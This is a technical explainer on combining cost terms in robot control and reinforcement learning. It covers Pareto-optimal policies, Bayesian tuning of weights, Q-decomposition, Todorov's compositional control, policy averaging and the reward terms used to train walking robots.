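Researchers have worked out the exact conditions for *Markov decision processes*, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and input. Roijers and colleagues consider processes with a finite number of states, an infinite horizon and discounted totals, and judge each policy by its average total on each term. The answer depends on what the designer prefers and which policies she allows:

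- If she values outcomes by a weighted sum, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for each set of weights. Allowing randomisation or dependence on time cannot improve the sum.
- If her preference is not a weighted sum but never favours doing worse on a term, and policies may randomise, then mixtures of those same deterministic policies are enough. A mixture draws one policy at the start, with fixed probabilities, and follows it throughout.
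- If her preference is not a weighted sum and policies must be deterministic, she needs the full Pareto front, including points that no weights select. The best policy may also have to change with time.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* confirms the convex case, where the achievable values form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. It also gives a single-decision example where weights miss some of the best deterministic choices. For average cost per step, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is enough for K terms.

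These results assume that every term refers to the same system. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies objectives that each measure performance under a different possible model of the system. For this case, it gives a sufficient condition for policies that depend only on the current state to reach the whole front, so a designer cannot assume that they always do.

Even in the convex case, weights do not determine a particular mixture. At w = 0.5, both extremes and every mixture of them have a weighted sum of 5, so an optimiser may return any of them. At any other weight, it returns one of the extremes. To get (5, 5), the designer has to set the probabilities directly.

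An average of (5, 5) may also be useless to her, because each run with the coin toss costs either (0, 10) or (10, 0). If a cost above 7 on either term damages the robot, every one of those runs damages it, and only (6, 6) is acceptable.

Roijers and colleagues show that the better action can depend on whether rewards are averaged before or after the user's valuation is applied. In their example, one action gives rewards of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and another always gives (1, 1). The user values an outcome by multiplying its two rewards. The first action's average reward is (1.5, 1.5), which would be worth 2.25, compared with 1 for the second. But both possible outcomes of the first action are worth 0, so the second is worth more to the user on average.

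The two calculations always agree when the user values outcomes by a weighted sum, as *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes. Otherwise the right one depends on who bears the results. Averaging first makes sense for someone who uses the policy many times and accumulates the results. A patient treated once cares about that one outcome, and may also object to a doctor choosing the treatment at random. In the guide's other example, a dam policy with some chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir is unacceptable to the town below, however good its average.

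If the robot can switch between behaviors during a run, it may not need to choose one at random. Suppose the rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) are available at every step. Alternating between the first two gives about 1.5 per step on each term, so every long run is balanced. Roijers and colleagues show that with discounting, alternation beats a constant (1, 1) on both terms whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. A robot that has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right can't alternate in this way.

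### Setting weights by hand

Engineers have traditionally tuned controllers by expertise and trial and error, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026). They pick weights, watch the result and adjust. *PRISM*, a paper on two-armed robots, describes this process as laborious and says that hand-tuned weights often fail when the task starts from a different position.

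Weights are hard to choose partly because few people can say how many units of squared effort a unit of squared distance is worth. Roijers and colleagues point out that people find it easier to choose between actual alternatives, and suggest computing a set of good policies and letting the user pick one. For the cart, a designer could watch runs with K at 0.390, 0.618 and 0.828 and choose the one she liked, without thinking about q and r. Choosing this way gets harder as terms are added, because the number of undominated policies typically grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

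### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation automates the trial and error. The engineer defines a score for a complete run and a range for each weight. The program tries some initial weights and fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the score of untried weights and how uncertain each prediction is. The program then tries the weights with the greatest expected improvement over the best score so far, updates the model and repeats. The method needs no formula linking weights to scores and suits robots because it uses few trials.

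Stenger and colleagues date its first use on robot hardware, for walking gaits, to 2007, and its first use for tuning a linear-quadratic regulator to 2016. They review 110 studies that tuned controllers on hardware.

In *Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Tuning of Torque-Level Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Fadini, Ingole and colleagues tuned the UR10e arm's controller to trace a hexagon with sides of 10 centimetres. They ran 100 initial trials and 200 guided ones in simulation, which took 66 minutes. The average tracking error fell 41.9% in simulation, from 2.29 to 1.33 millimetres, and 25.8% on the real arm, from 3.1 to 2.3 millimetres. They used a version of Bayesian optimisation that assumes only a few of the parameters matter. A standard version reduced the error in simulation to only 1.61 millimetres.

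It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the weights, because only four of the twelve tuned parameters were cost weights. The other eight were feedback gains, which correct the arm's motion between plans. One gain rose from 1 to 28.7 and another from 1 to 89.2. The position weight fell from 100,000 to 41,000, which Fadini and colleagues take as a sign that the original tracking was too aggressive. But the torque weight fell by a slightly larger proportion, from 0.01 to 0.0037, so the ratio of position to torque weight rose only from 10 million to about 11 million. The joint velocity weight about doubled relative to the position weight, as did the weights on approaching the joint and torque limits, whose own values stayed fixed.

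There is also a problem with the score, which combined the accumulated cost of the run (weighted 0.8) and the time the planner took (weighted 0.2). As the paper defines it, the accumulated cost uses the weights under test, so smaller weights would improve the score even if the arm moved exactly the same way, and all four weights did shrink. The errors in millimetres do not have this flaw, but they come from the same hexagon the program used for tuning, so they do not show how the parameters would perform on other paths.

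*TurboMPC* (2026), which tuned a controller for racing a car, gives clearer evidence that weights matter. The search used more than 256 simulated trials and varied the weights on a logarithmic scale, so that doubling a weight counted as the same change whatever its starting value. It held the weights on abrupt input changes constant, which fixed the overall scale and so avoided testing sets of weights that differed only by a common factor.

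On the vehicle, the weights found by the search gave faster racing than the hand-tuned ones. The hand-tuned controller had followed its reference inputs too closely and braked at every turn, even when the car could have gone faster. The search raised the weight on time and lowered the weights on matching the reference torques. It also tuned the model's tyre friction, but that changed little, and *TurboMPC* considers its effect probably negligible.

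An automatic tuner still needs a score, and the score often has its own weights. Choosing one of these wrongly is a specification error, just as it is in the controller. Stenger and colleagues explain the method with a cart that balances a pole, and their score uses hand-chosen weights of 10 on each state variable and 1 on the input. *PRISM* adds up a cost at every step and a final cost for success or failure.

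But the score can be closer to what the designer wants, because it is measured once at the end of a run and can be lap time or success at the task, while the planner's cost has to guide it at every step. Multi-objective Bayesian optimisation, which researchers first applied to robot gaits in 2013, searches for a set of trade-offs, so the designer can choose among results instead of fixing the outer weights in advance.

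### Changing weights during a run

All these methods set the weights before the robot starts work. *Online Weight-adaptive Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Kostadinov and Scaramuzza, 2020) instead updates them while a simulated quadrotor flies. The controller plans with the current weights, then holds the plan fixed and raises the weights on the state variables with the largest predicted errors, and it repeats these two steps throughout the flight. A penalty on large weights stops them from growing without limit.

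For a single state variable, let s be the sum of its squared errors over the plan. The update picks the weight q that maximises qs − λq², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This gives q = s/(2λ), and substituting it back gives a cost of s²/(4λ). The weight grows with the error, so if the two steps settle on a solution, the controller behaves as if it had a fixed cost that rises with the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Multipliers on constraints also adjust weights automatically, by rising while the system exceeds a limit.

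Kostadinov and Scaramuzza report up to 70% better tracking accuracy than with fixed weights, but only in simulation. They accept that fixed weights are preferable in many situations because experts choose them with stability in mind. The stability proof for the linear-quadratic regulator relies on a value function that falls at every step, but that function changes when the weights change during a run.

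## Can the best controller for a sum be built from the best controllers for its terms?

An engineer who changes the weights in a cost, or adds a term, normally has to compute a new controller. Combining stored controllers that are each best for one term would save work, but it generally fails because the lowest achievable total cost is not generally the sum of the lowest achievable costs of the terms, even though the terms' costs add up for any given policy.

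### Values add, minima do not

Fix a policy π, and let Vᵢ^π(x) be the total of term i from state x when the controller follows π. The value of the weighted sum is then

V^π(x) = w₁V₁^π(x) + w₂V₂^π(x) + … + wₘVₘ^π(x).

The policy determines the run, so this only regroups the costs of one run, as in the first section. The same holds for noisy systems, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

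For the best policy there is only an inequality. With two terms,

min over π of [ w₁V₁^π(x) + w₂V₂^π(x) ] ≥ w₁ · (min over π of V₁^π(x)) + w₂ · (min over π of V₂^π(x)).

Each minimum on the right can come from a different policy, but on the left a single policy must minimize the weighted sum. With positive weights, the two sides are equal only if one policy minimizes both terms.

For the cart from the first section, with weights of 1 and a start at x = 1, the jump is best for the x² term alone. Its total is 1, which is unavoidable given the starting position. Standing still is best for the u² term alone, with a total of 0. These minima add up to 1, but the lowest total for the sum is 1.618. At that optimum, the x² term totals 1.171 and the u² term 0.447, and the amounts by which they exceed their own minima add up to the gap of 0.618.

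Combining the two controllers directly does not reach the optimum either. Adding their inputs gives the jump again, since one of the inputs is always zero, and the total is 2. Averaging them removes half the distance per step and gives a total of 1.667. An average with a weight of 0.618 on the jump would be optimal, but that number can't be determined from the two controllers alone, because it depends on the ratio of the weights on the cost terms and the controllers are the same for any such weights.

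### Modules that report costs

A controller records which input is best for its term but not how much worse the other inputs are. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) keep that information by giving each term its own learning module. The module estimates each available input's Q-value, which is the total of that term if the system applies the input now and continues from there. A central arbitrator adds up the modules' Q-values for each input and picks the input with the best sum.

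Suppose three inputs have Q-values of (0, 10), (4, 4) and (10, 0) for two cost terms. If each module only recommended its lowest-cost input, one would recommend the first and the other the third. The arbitrator adds the Q-values to get 10, 8 and 10, so it chooses the second input as a compromise.

The difficulty is that a Q-value depends on later inputs, and a module running ordinary Q-learning estimates its costs as though it alone will choose them. Suppose a delivery robot is at a fork, with one module's customer a step to the left and the other's a step to the right. The robot can go left, go right or wait, and the run ends when it reaches either customer. Each module's cost is 1 per step, plus 10 if the robot reaches the other module's customer.

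| Input | Left module | Right module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Go right | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Wait | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Each module calculates the cost of waiting as 2, because its calculation assumes that the robot will turn towards that module's customer at the next step. The arbitrator therefore picks waiting. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it picks waiting again. The robot stays at the fork forever, and the true total cost rises by 2 per step.

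Russell and Zimdars found that a different learning rule, Sarsa, removes the error. Sarsa uses the Q-value of the input that the system actually applies at the next state, instead of the lowest Q-value there, as Q-learning does. Each module then evaluates the joint policy, and values under one shared policy add up. If the robot is going to turn left at the next step, waiting costs 2 for one module and 12 for the other, and the sum of 14 is worse than the 12 for going left at once. Russell and Zimdars report that the system reaches the globally optimal policy when every module uses Sarsa, whereas local Q-learning leads to suboptimal behaviour.

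The same mistake raises the cart's total cost only slightly. If each module plans as though it were alone, the arbitrator minimises u² + (x + u)² and removes half the distance per step. From x = 1, this gives a total cost of 1.667, against an optimum of 1.6180. The true totals under that policy are 1.333 for distance and 0.333 for effort. If the arbitrator uses these totals as the future costs, it minimises u² + 1.667(x + u)² and removes 0.625 of the distance per step, which lowers the total cost to 1.6182.

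In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) call the faulty assumption egocentric planning and show that it overestimates the value of states where the modules disagree, as they do at the fork. They also examine agnostic planning, which makes no assumption about what will control the later inputs, and find it inefficient around danger zones. They propose a third method, empathic planning.

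Q-decomposition can also make learning more efficient, because some modules need far fewer states and inputs than the whole problem has. But to predict a term's future cost under the joint policy, a module needs information about later inputs, which may depend on variables that matter only to other modules.

Separate Q-values also let a user switch terms off. *Strategy Masking* (2025) trains a system to estimate the value of each reward component separately, then hides some components when the system chooses its actions. The method can be applied after training, but the remaining values may then describe behaviour that the system has abandoned. Suppose the cart's modules have learned their costs under the optimal policy for both terms, and the user hides the distance term. The arbitrator minimises u² + 0.447(x + u)², so the cart still removes 31% of the distance per step. Standing still would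 minimise effort, but the effort module's estimates still include the pushes that the old policy would have made later. Retraining the effort module under the new policy would remove the error.

### Reusing policies under new weights

*Successor features*, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, apply the same linearity to changing weights. For each stored policy π, the learner estimates the unweighted future total of every term:

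ψᵢ^π(x, u) = the total of term i if the system applies u now and follows π afterwards.

For any weights, the policy's Q-value is then w₁ψ₁^π + … + wₘψₘ^π. A designer who changes the weights can re-evaluate every stored policy by recomputing this sum, without running the system again.

*Generalised policy improvement* then builds a new policy from the stored ones. At each state, it computes the Q-value of every input under every stored policy and applies the input with the lowest value. From any state, the new policy's cost is no higher than that of any stored policy. This bound already holds if the controller applies one such input and then follows the best stored policy, and the same argument applies again at the next state.

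Suppose the designer has stored the cart's policies for the weight ratios 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, and now wants equal weights. From a start at 10, the stored policies have costs of 183.4 and 173.7 at the new weights. Applying generalised policy improvement to them gives a policy that removes 0.635 of the distance per step and has a cost of 161.9, against an optimum of 161.8. Even a policy built from just the two single-term controllers comes close, removing two thirds of the distance per step with a cost of 162.5.

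This works so well for the cart because improving one input at a time is nearly enough. Other tasks require a commitment over several steps. Suppose the stored policies lead to two exits that cost (0, 10) and (10, 0), and a third exit that costs (3, 3) lies behind a second junction. Both stored policies would turn back at that junction, so under their Q-values, a step towards it is only a detour to an exit that costs 10 at equal weights. The improved policy therefore never takes that step, although the third exit costs only 6.

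Small changes in weight are safer. If a term costs between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, its total lies between 0 and 100 under any policy. If its weight changes by 0.1, the old best policy's total cost is therefore at most 10 higher than the new best policy's. Adding a new term, however, requires the learner to estimate that term's total for every stored policy.

### A class of problems where solutions mix exactly

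Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, restricts the problem so that the minimum in Bellman's equation disappears. The system has *passive dynamics* p(x′|x), the probabilities of each next state when the controller does nothing. The controller replaces them with probabilities π(x′|x) of its own choice and pays a running cost of

q(x) + KL(π‖p), where KL(π‖p) = the sum over x′ of π(x′|x) · log(π(x′|x)/p(x′|x)).

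The first part can be any cost on the state. The second, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, is zero if the controller leaves the system alone and grows as it interferes more. The controller cannot cause a transition whose passive probability is zero.

Todorov illustrates this with a fair coin, where heads costs 1 and tails costs 0. Doing nothing costs 0.5 on average. Forcing tails costs log 2, or 0.69, all of it for control. The best choice lowers the probability of heads to 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38.

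Let v be the value function of the best policy. Bellman's equation is

v(x) = q(x) + the minimum over π of the sum over x′ of π(x′|x) · [ log(π(x′|x)/p(x′|x)) + v(x′) ].

Now define z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which Todorov calls the *desirability* of a state. The bracket becomes log(π/(p·z)), and the minimum occurs when π(x′|x) is proportional to p(x′|x)·z(x′). Substituting this back gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · the sum over x′ of p(x′|x) z(x′).

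No minimum is left, and the equation is linear in z. If z₁ and z₂ both satisfy it, so does w₁z₁ + w₂z₂.

This gives the composition theorem in Todorov, *Compositionality of optimal control laws*. Take several problems with the same passive dynamics, the same running cost and the same set of terminal states, but different terminal costs f₁, f₂ and so on. At a terminal state, z is exp(−f). The weighted sum of the solutions is therefore the exact solution for the terminal cost

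f(x) = −log( w₁exp(−f₁(x)) + w₂exp(−f₂(x)) + … ).

This formula is a soft minimum. With equal weights of ½, a final state that costs 1 on one goal and 5 on the other gets 1.675, and a state that costs 3 on both gets 3. A weighted sum with the same weights would give both states 3, but the soft minimum is lower for the one that nearly meets one goal. The theorem therefore applies to tasks of the form "reach either goal", not "satisfy both requirements", which is what a designer usually means by adding cost terms.

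The composite controller is a mixture of the component controllers, and its proportions depend on the state:

mₖ(x) = wₖzₖ(x) / (w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x) + …).

At equal weights, if the remaining cost is 2 for one goal and 4 for the other, the controller for the lower-cost goal makes up 88% of the mixture. If the costs are 2 and 12, it makes up more than 99.99%. Todorov tried this on a simulated two-joint arm with two targets, using a grid of about 20 million states. The composite controller took the hand to one target or the other depending on where it started, and could switch targets if something pushed the hand. According to Todorov, placing the targets closer together or making the terminal costs less steep would produce a controller that interpolates between them.

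The soft minimum can also combine quadratic costs into costs with other shapes. In one of Todorov's examples, a point moves along a line for 10 seconds under slight noise, and the components are seven quadratic terminal costs with centres from −1.5 to 1.5. The combined cost has a nearly flat valley where all final positions are about equally good. The resulting controller saves energy by pushing the point into the valley and then doing nothing. No single linear-quadratic regulator behaves this way, but computing this controller requires only the formulas for seven of them.

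A designer may not want to store a solution for every task. Todorov took 200 tasks that differed only in where the system should leave a disc-shaped region, and looked for a smaller set of building blocks. Combinations of 40 or 70 building blocks approximated the solution well over most of the region's 24,520 interior states. Near the edge, however, the combined z was sometimes negative, and the method gave no value at those states because it needs the logarithm of z.

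### What the exact result requires

Requiring a shared running cost is very restrictive for composite cost functions, because most of their terms are running costs. If two problems have different state costs q, their z functions satisfy different equations, and the sum of those functions satisfies neither. A designer can therefore mix solutions for different destinations, but not a controller for low joint speed with one for upright posture.

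The dynamics have to fit as well. The key restriction, according to Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, is that noise and control must act in the same directions. A car in a crosswind violates it, because the wind can push the car sideways but the driver cannot. The control cost is also tied to the noise and is high when the noise is small. Todorov suggests compensating by raising the state costs q, up to the point where exp(−q) becomes too small for the computer to represent.

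Problems in this class can approximate some ordinary problems. On a machine-repair problem with 100 states and 50 time steps, Todorov's approximation produced a policy whose cost was 0.9% above the optimum, compared with 64% above for a random policy. He had no general bound on the error.

There is one version in which weighted sums of running costs do compose. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, add a parameter α for aversion to risk, where α = 0 gives Todorov's original problem. At α = 1, Bellman's equation becomes

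v(x) = q(x) + the sum over x′ of p(x′|x) v(x′),

which is linear in both v and q. The best value functions for separate terms can then be added with any non-negative weights.

But this is also the equation for the cost of leaving the system alone. Dvijotham and Todorov explain the link through a game in which an adversary can alter the transition probabilities after the controller has chosen them, but is penalized for doing so. Their formula for the adversary's best response shows that at α = 1 the adversary restores the passive dynamics exactly. So the sums compose because the value function is that of a fixed policy, doing nothing. The controller still acts, and its policy is the one that a single step of policy improvement on doing nothing would give.

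### Averaging random policies

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses similar mathematics for ordinary inputs. The learner minimises the usual cost plus log π(u|x) at each step, which penalises predictable choices. Apart from a constant, this added term is the Kullback-Leibler cost of departing from uniformly random inputs. The best policy for term i gives each input u probability exp(Vᵢ(x) − Qᵢ(x, u)), so inputs with lower Qᵢ are more likely but others remain possible.

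To satisfy two terms at once, one can average their Q-values and choose inputs with probability proportional to exp(−(Q₁ + Q₂)/2), which is equivalent to √(π₁π₂) up to normalization. An input is then likely only if neither policy gives it a very low probability, so the combined policy favors inputs that are acceptable for both terms, not just one.

It is only approximately optimal, because Q₁ and Q₂ each describe a future under a different policy. The error has a limit, though, which depends on how much the two policies disagree. Define the disagreement at a state as

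D(x) = −log( the sum over u of √(π₁(u|x) π₂(u|x)) ).

D is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. Substituting the formula for the policies into the averaged Bellman equation shows that the combined policy's total equals the average of the two optimal totals plus the expected sum of D over the states it visits, discounted in the same way as the costs. The optimum for the averaged cost cannot be lower than the average of the two optima, for the reason given at the start of this section, so the combined policy's total exceeds that optimum by at most the discounted sum of D. Haarnoja and colleagues proved bounds of this kind in 2018.

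With two available inputs, the size of D depends on whether both policies have strong preferences:

| Probability of the first input, policy 1 | Probability of the first input, policy 2 | Disagreement D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

Averaging should therefore work well if one policy gives all actions similar probabilities wherever the other strongly favors some of them. At the delivery robot's fork, the two policies strongly favor opposite actions, so the bound grows with every step that the robot waits.

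### What composition has achieved on robots

Haarnoja and colleagues tried the averaging on a real robot arm. One policy had learned to stack Lego blocks and another to avoid an obstacle, and the combined policy did both. This is a favourable case for the method because, when the arm is far from the obstacle, most movements are about equally good for avoiding it.

Exact mixing has been used more in simulation. Dvijotham and Todorov mention controllers for animated characters, and *Hierarchy Through Composition with Multitask LMDPs* blends previously learned tasks so that they run at the same time. *Compositionality of Linearly Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Song, Wan and colleagues, 2020) uses the rule to give teams of simulated drones a controller for a new target without further sampling. It mixes the controllers for old targets, giving more weight to targets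 closer to the new one.

The theorem guarantees that this controller is optimal for the mixed terminal cost, but that cost may not be lowest at the new target. Suppose the old targets are at −1 and 1, the new one is at 0, and each old terminal cost is d/2 times the squared distance from its target. With d = 5, the mixed cost is 2.5 at the new target and only 0.69 at each old one, so the drone does best to fly to an old target. With d = 0.5, the mixed cost is 0.25 at the new target and 0.38 at each old one, so the drone flies to the new target. Mixing gives a new destination between the old targets only if they are close together or their costs are shallow.

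Wan, Gahlawat and colleagues (2021) make another approximation to handle teams of drones in *Distributed Algorithms for Linearly-Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*. They keep the computation manageable by having each drone plan only for itself and its neighbours, and note that the result is usually suboptimal for the whole team unless every drone can communicate with every other.

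Mixing controllers also does not guarantee safety. *Generalization of Safe Optimal Control Actions on Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Song, Wan and colleagues, 2021) adds limits on the input that keep drones inside a known safe region. These limits are linear in the input, so if all the component inputs satisfy the same limit at a given state, any mixture of them does too. The mixed input still passes through a final filter that enforces the limits for the new task. Where the filter changes the input, the composition theorem no longer guarantees that the result is optimal. Song and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with a single drone and with teams of drones among obstacles.

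## How does a learned controller use the total cost?

Engineers train most learned controllers on the weighted sum itself rather than having them combine ready-made solutions. A neural network can imitate a planner that minimises the sum, supply a planner with a model or a value function, or learn by trial and error with the negated sum as its reward. In each case, training normally uses at most one cost value per time step, with no record of which terms it came from.

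### Imitating a planner

Planning can be too slow for a robot that must react within milliseconds, while a trained network turns a sensor reading into an input almost at once. *Guided policy search* therefore uses a planner during training and only the network afterwards. *Learning Modular Robot Control Policies* (Whitman, Travers and Choset, 2021) applies a method of this kind to robots that users assemble from legs, wheels and bodies. The cost adds the velocity error to penalties on input size, abrupt input changes, and the body's roll, pitch and height. The algorithm repeatedly fits a dynamics model to recorded motion, uses the model to plan low-cost trajectories, and trains the network to reproduce the planned inputs.

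Plain imitation is fragile, because the network's errors can compound along a trajectory, as *Guided Policy Search using Sequential Convex Programming for Initialization of Trajectory Optimization* (2021) points out. A small error takes the robot to a state that no plan visited, where the next error may be larger. Guided policy search reduces the problem by keeping the plans close to what the network already does. If p is the planner's controller and π the network's, the core of the two updates in *A Learning Framework for High Precision Industrial Assembly* (2018) is

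planner: choose p to minimise the average total cost under p + ν · KL(p‖π)

network: adjust π to imitate p,

where ν sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement. Suppose the cart from the first section is at 10, both weights are 1, and the planner values the next state at 1.618x². The best input is −6.18. If the network would apply −2 and the penalty is 2.618 times the squared difference between the two inputs, the planner chooses −4.09, which is halfway. The network moves towards −4.09, and the next plan can go further.

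A second limit keeps each plan close to the previous one, because the fitted model is accurate only near the recorded motion. *Learning to Optimize Neural Nets* (2017) enforces this limit with a multiplier that rises until the plan satisfies the limit. Montgomery (2016), in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent*, derived a simpler version that is guaranteed to improve in linear and convex settings. For nonlinear systems, the analysis only bounds the error of the imitation step.

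The network in guided policy search receives states and the inputs to apply in them, but not the cost. The cart's plans would be the same if both weights were 4, so the training data would be identical for the two costs. If the imitation error is an unweighted squared difference between inputs, an error of 0.1 counts the same beside a cliff as in an open field, although its effect on the total cost may be very different.

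### Planning with learned parts

Engineers can also keep the planner at run time and learn the parts it lacks. From each recorded step, with state x, input u and next state x′, a model f̂ and a value function V̂ learn as follows:

model: adjust f̂ to reduce the squared difference between f̂(x, u) and x′

value: move V̂(x) towards c(x, u) + V̂(x′).

The controller then runs MPC with f̂ as its model and V̂ as its terminal cost.

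A designer can change the weights without retraining the model, which does not depend on the cost, but the value function depends on the total cost and becomes out of date. Suppose the cart's value function, 1.618x², comes from training with equal weights, and the designer then raises the weight on effort to 4. The best controller would now remove 0.390 of the remaining distance per step. Using the new weights with the old value function, a planner that looks one step ahead removes 0.288, and one that looks three steps ahead removes 0.375. A longer horizon makes the old value function matter less but takes more computation, which is why Whitman and colleagues preferred to train a network that needs no planner at run time.

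Optimising against a learned function can also favour solutions that the function wrongly rates highly. *Shape Your Body* (2026) shows this in a related problem, robot body design. The method adjusts hundreds of body parameters in the direction that a learned value function predicts will improve walking. Without a penalty for moving away from a reference design, the predicted value kept rising while the measured return collapsed after 10 to 20 adjustments. The resulting designs for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, scored on average 18.9 points below the random starting designs, compared with 20.6 points above them when the penalty was used.

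### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning needs no planner. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for training walking robots in simulation. One network is the policy, which assigns a probability to each control input. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the value V(x) of the current policy. The signs are reversed relative to cost, so higher values are better.

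After each step, the algorithm compares the reward r(t) and the value of the next state with the value that the critic had predicted:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)).

Here γ is the discount factor. The *advantage* of the input combines this difference with later ones,

A(t) = δ(t) + γλδ(t+1) + (γλ)²δ(t+2) + …,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later differences count. A positive advantage means that the input turned out better than the critic had predicted. PPO then adjusts the policy to increase the average of

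min[ ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ],

where ρ is the input's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. With the common choice ε = 0.2, an input with a positive advantage gains nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. The critic meanwhile moves V(x(t)) towards V(x(t)) + A(t).

The cost affects both networks only through r(t). A step with a tracking reward of 0.9 and a torque penalty of 0.1 is therefore indistinguishable from one with a tracking reward of 0.8 and no penalty. The same is true of FastSAC, which Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used instead of PPO in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*. FastSAC stores each past step for reuse with a single reward number. Neither algorithm needs the derivative of the reward, so the terms can jump, as they can with sampling planners.

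### Nine terms for a walking robot

Rudin and colleagues trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to follow commanded velocities over slopes, stairs and obstacles. Their reward has nine terms and uses the function φ(e) = exp(−e²/0.25), which is 1 when the error e is zero and approaches 0 as the error grows.

| Term | Reward | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways velocity | φ(error) | 1 | Follow the command |
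| Turning rate | φ(error) | 0.5 | Follow the command |
| Vertical velocity | −(velocity)² | 4 | Stop the body bouncing |
| Roll and pitch rates | −(rates)² | 0.05 | Stop the body rocking |
| Joint motion | −(accelerations)² − (velocities)² | 0.001 | Smooth movement |
| Joint torques | −(torques)² | 0.00002 | Smooth movement, less effort |
| Action rate | −(rate of change of joint targets)² | 0.25 | Smooth commands |
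| Collisions | −number of collisions | 0.001 | Keep knees and shanks clear |
| Foot air time | Time in the air − 0.5 s, summed over the feet | 2 | Longer steps |

The software multiplies each weight by the time step of 0.02 seconds, so perfect tracking adds 1.5 per second to the total reward. A vertical velocity of 0.5 metres per second subtracts 1 per second, which cancels the reward for perfect forward and sideways tracking. A torque of 20 newton-metres at each of the robot's twelve joints subtracts only about 0.1 per second. The collision term has almost no effect at its published weight, since one continuous contact subtracts 0.001 per second. Letting the body touch the ground matters far more because it ends the run.

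In under 20 minutes of training on one graphics card, 4,096 simulated robots took about 147 million steps, equivalent to 34 days of walking. The policy always settled on a trot, but often with faults such as dragging a leg or holding the body too high or too low. Rudin and colleagues removed these faults by tuning the weights, and the resulting policy worked on the real robot.

The same reward worked for an older ANYmal and for one carrying an arm, but Rudin and colleagues reduced the torque penalty for the lighter Unitree A1. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) trains the A1 with a different algorithm and many of the same reward terms. Yet its torque weight, relative to its weight on forward and sideways tracking, is nearly seven times as large as the one Rudin and colleagues used for ANYmal. Published weights are therefore a starting point for tuning, even when the terms look the same.

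### Twenty-three terms in 2026

*Shape Your Body* trains policies for up to 50 different robots with one reward. To keep the reward's scale similar across robots, it averages joint terms over the joints and foot terms over the feet.

| Purpose | Terms, with weights in brackets |
|---|---|
| Follow the command | Forward and sideways velocity (2), turning rate (1) |
| Keep going | Two constant rewards for each step before the run ends (0.05 each) |
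| Steady the body | Vertical velocity (2), acceleration (0.0001), roll and pitch rates (0.05), roll and pitch angles (10), height error (30) |
| Keep joints in range | Distance from the normal pose (20), position beyond the limits (40), speed above 90% of the limit (5) |
| Reduce effort and wear | Joint velocity (0.0004), joint acceleration (0.000005), torque (0.0004), power (0.0004) |
| Smooth the commands | Change since the last input (3), change in that change (0.1) |
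| Avoid self-contact | Number of self-collisions (2) |
| Improve the steps | Short steps (3), left and right feet both off the ground (1), slipping (0.1), downward foot speed (0.2) |

The tracking terms have the same form as in 2021. Most of the added terms specify how the robot should move, such as its posture and how it places its feet. The reward is also no longer a plain sum:

r = max( tracking + k · (first constant reward − penalties), 0 ) + k · (second constant reward),

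where k rises from 0 to 1 during training. The floor at zero means that a struggling robot cannot gain by falling and ending the run early, a mistake that the next section covers. It also hides some improvements. If tracking earns 1.2 and the penalties fall from 2.0 to 1.3, the first part of the reward is zero both times at k = 1, leaving the small constant rewards aside. At k = 0.5, it rises from 0.2 to 0.55.

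Seo and colleagues argue for fewer reward terms, saying that rewards with more than 20 are hard to tune and often make training brittle. For walking humanoids, they use fewer than ten: velocity tracking, foot height, a default pose, foot orientation, an upright torso, smooth inputs and a reward for not falling. Their policies trained in 15 minutes and transferred to real humanoids, so walking does not require a long list of terms. But their experiments compare algorithms, not reward lengths, so they do not show that the short reward caused the fast training.

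### Why penalties start small

At the start of training, the policy moves almost at random, so its movements are clumsy and incur large penalties. It may then learn to stand still. Suppose the command is 1 metre per second and the reward is φ(error) minus a penalty of 0.2 for moving:

| Speed (m/s) | Tracking reward | Total, full penalty | Total, quarter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
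| 0.2 | 0.077 | −0.123 | 0.027 |
| 0.8 | 0.852 | 0.652 | 0.802 |

With the full penalty, walking at 0.8 metres per second is much better than standing still, but the first slow steps are worse. An algorithm that improves the policy in small increments may therefore never reach the faster walk. With a quarter of the penalty, even the slow steps are better than standing still. The designer can restore the full penalty once the robot walks, so the final objective is unchanged.

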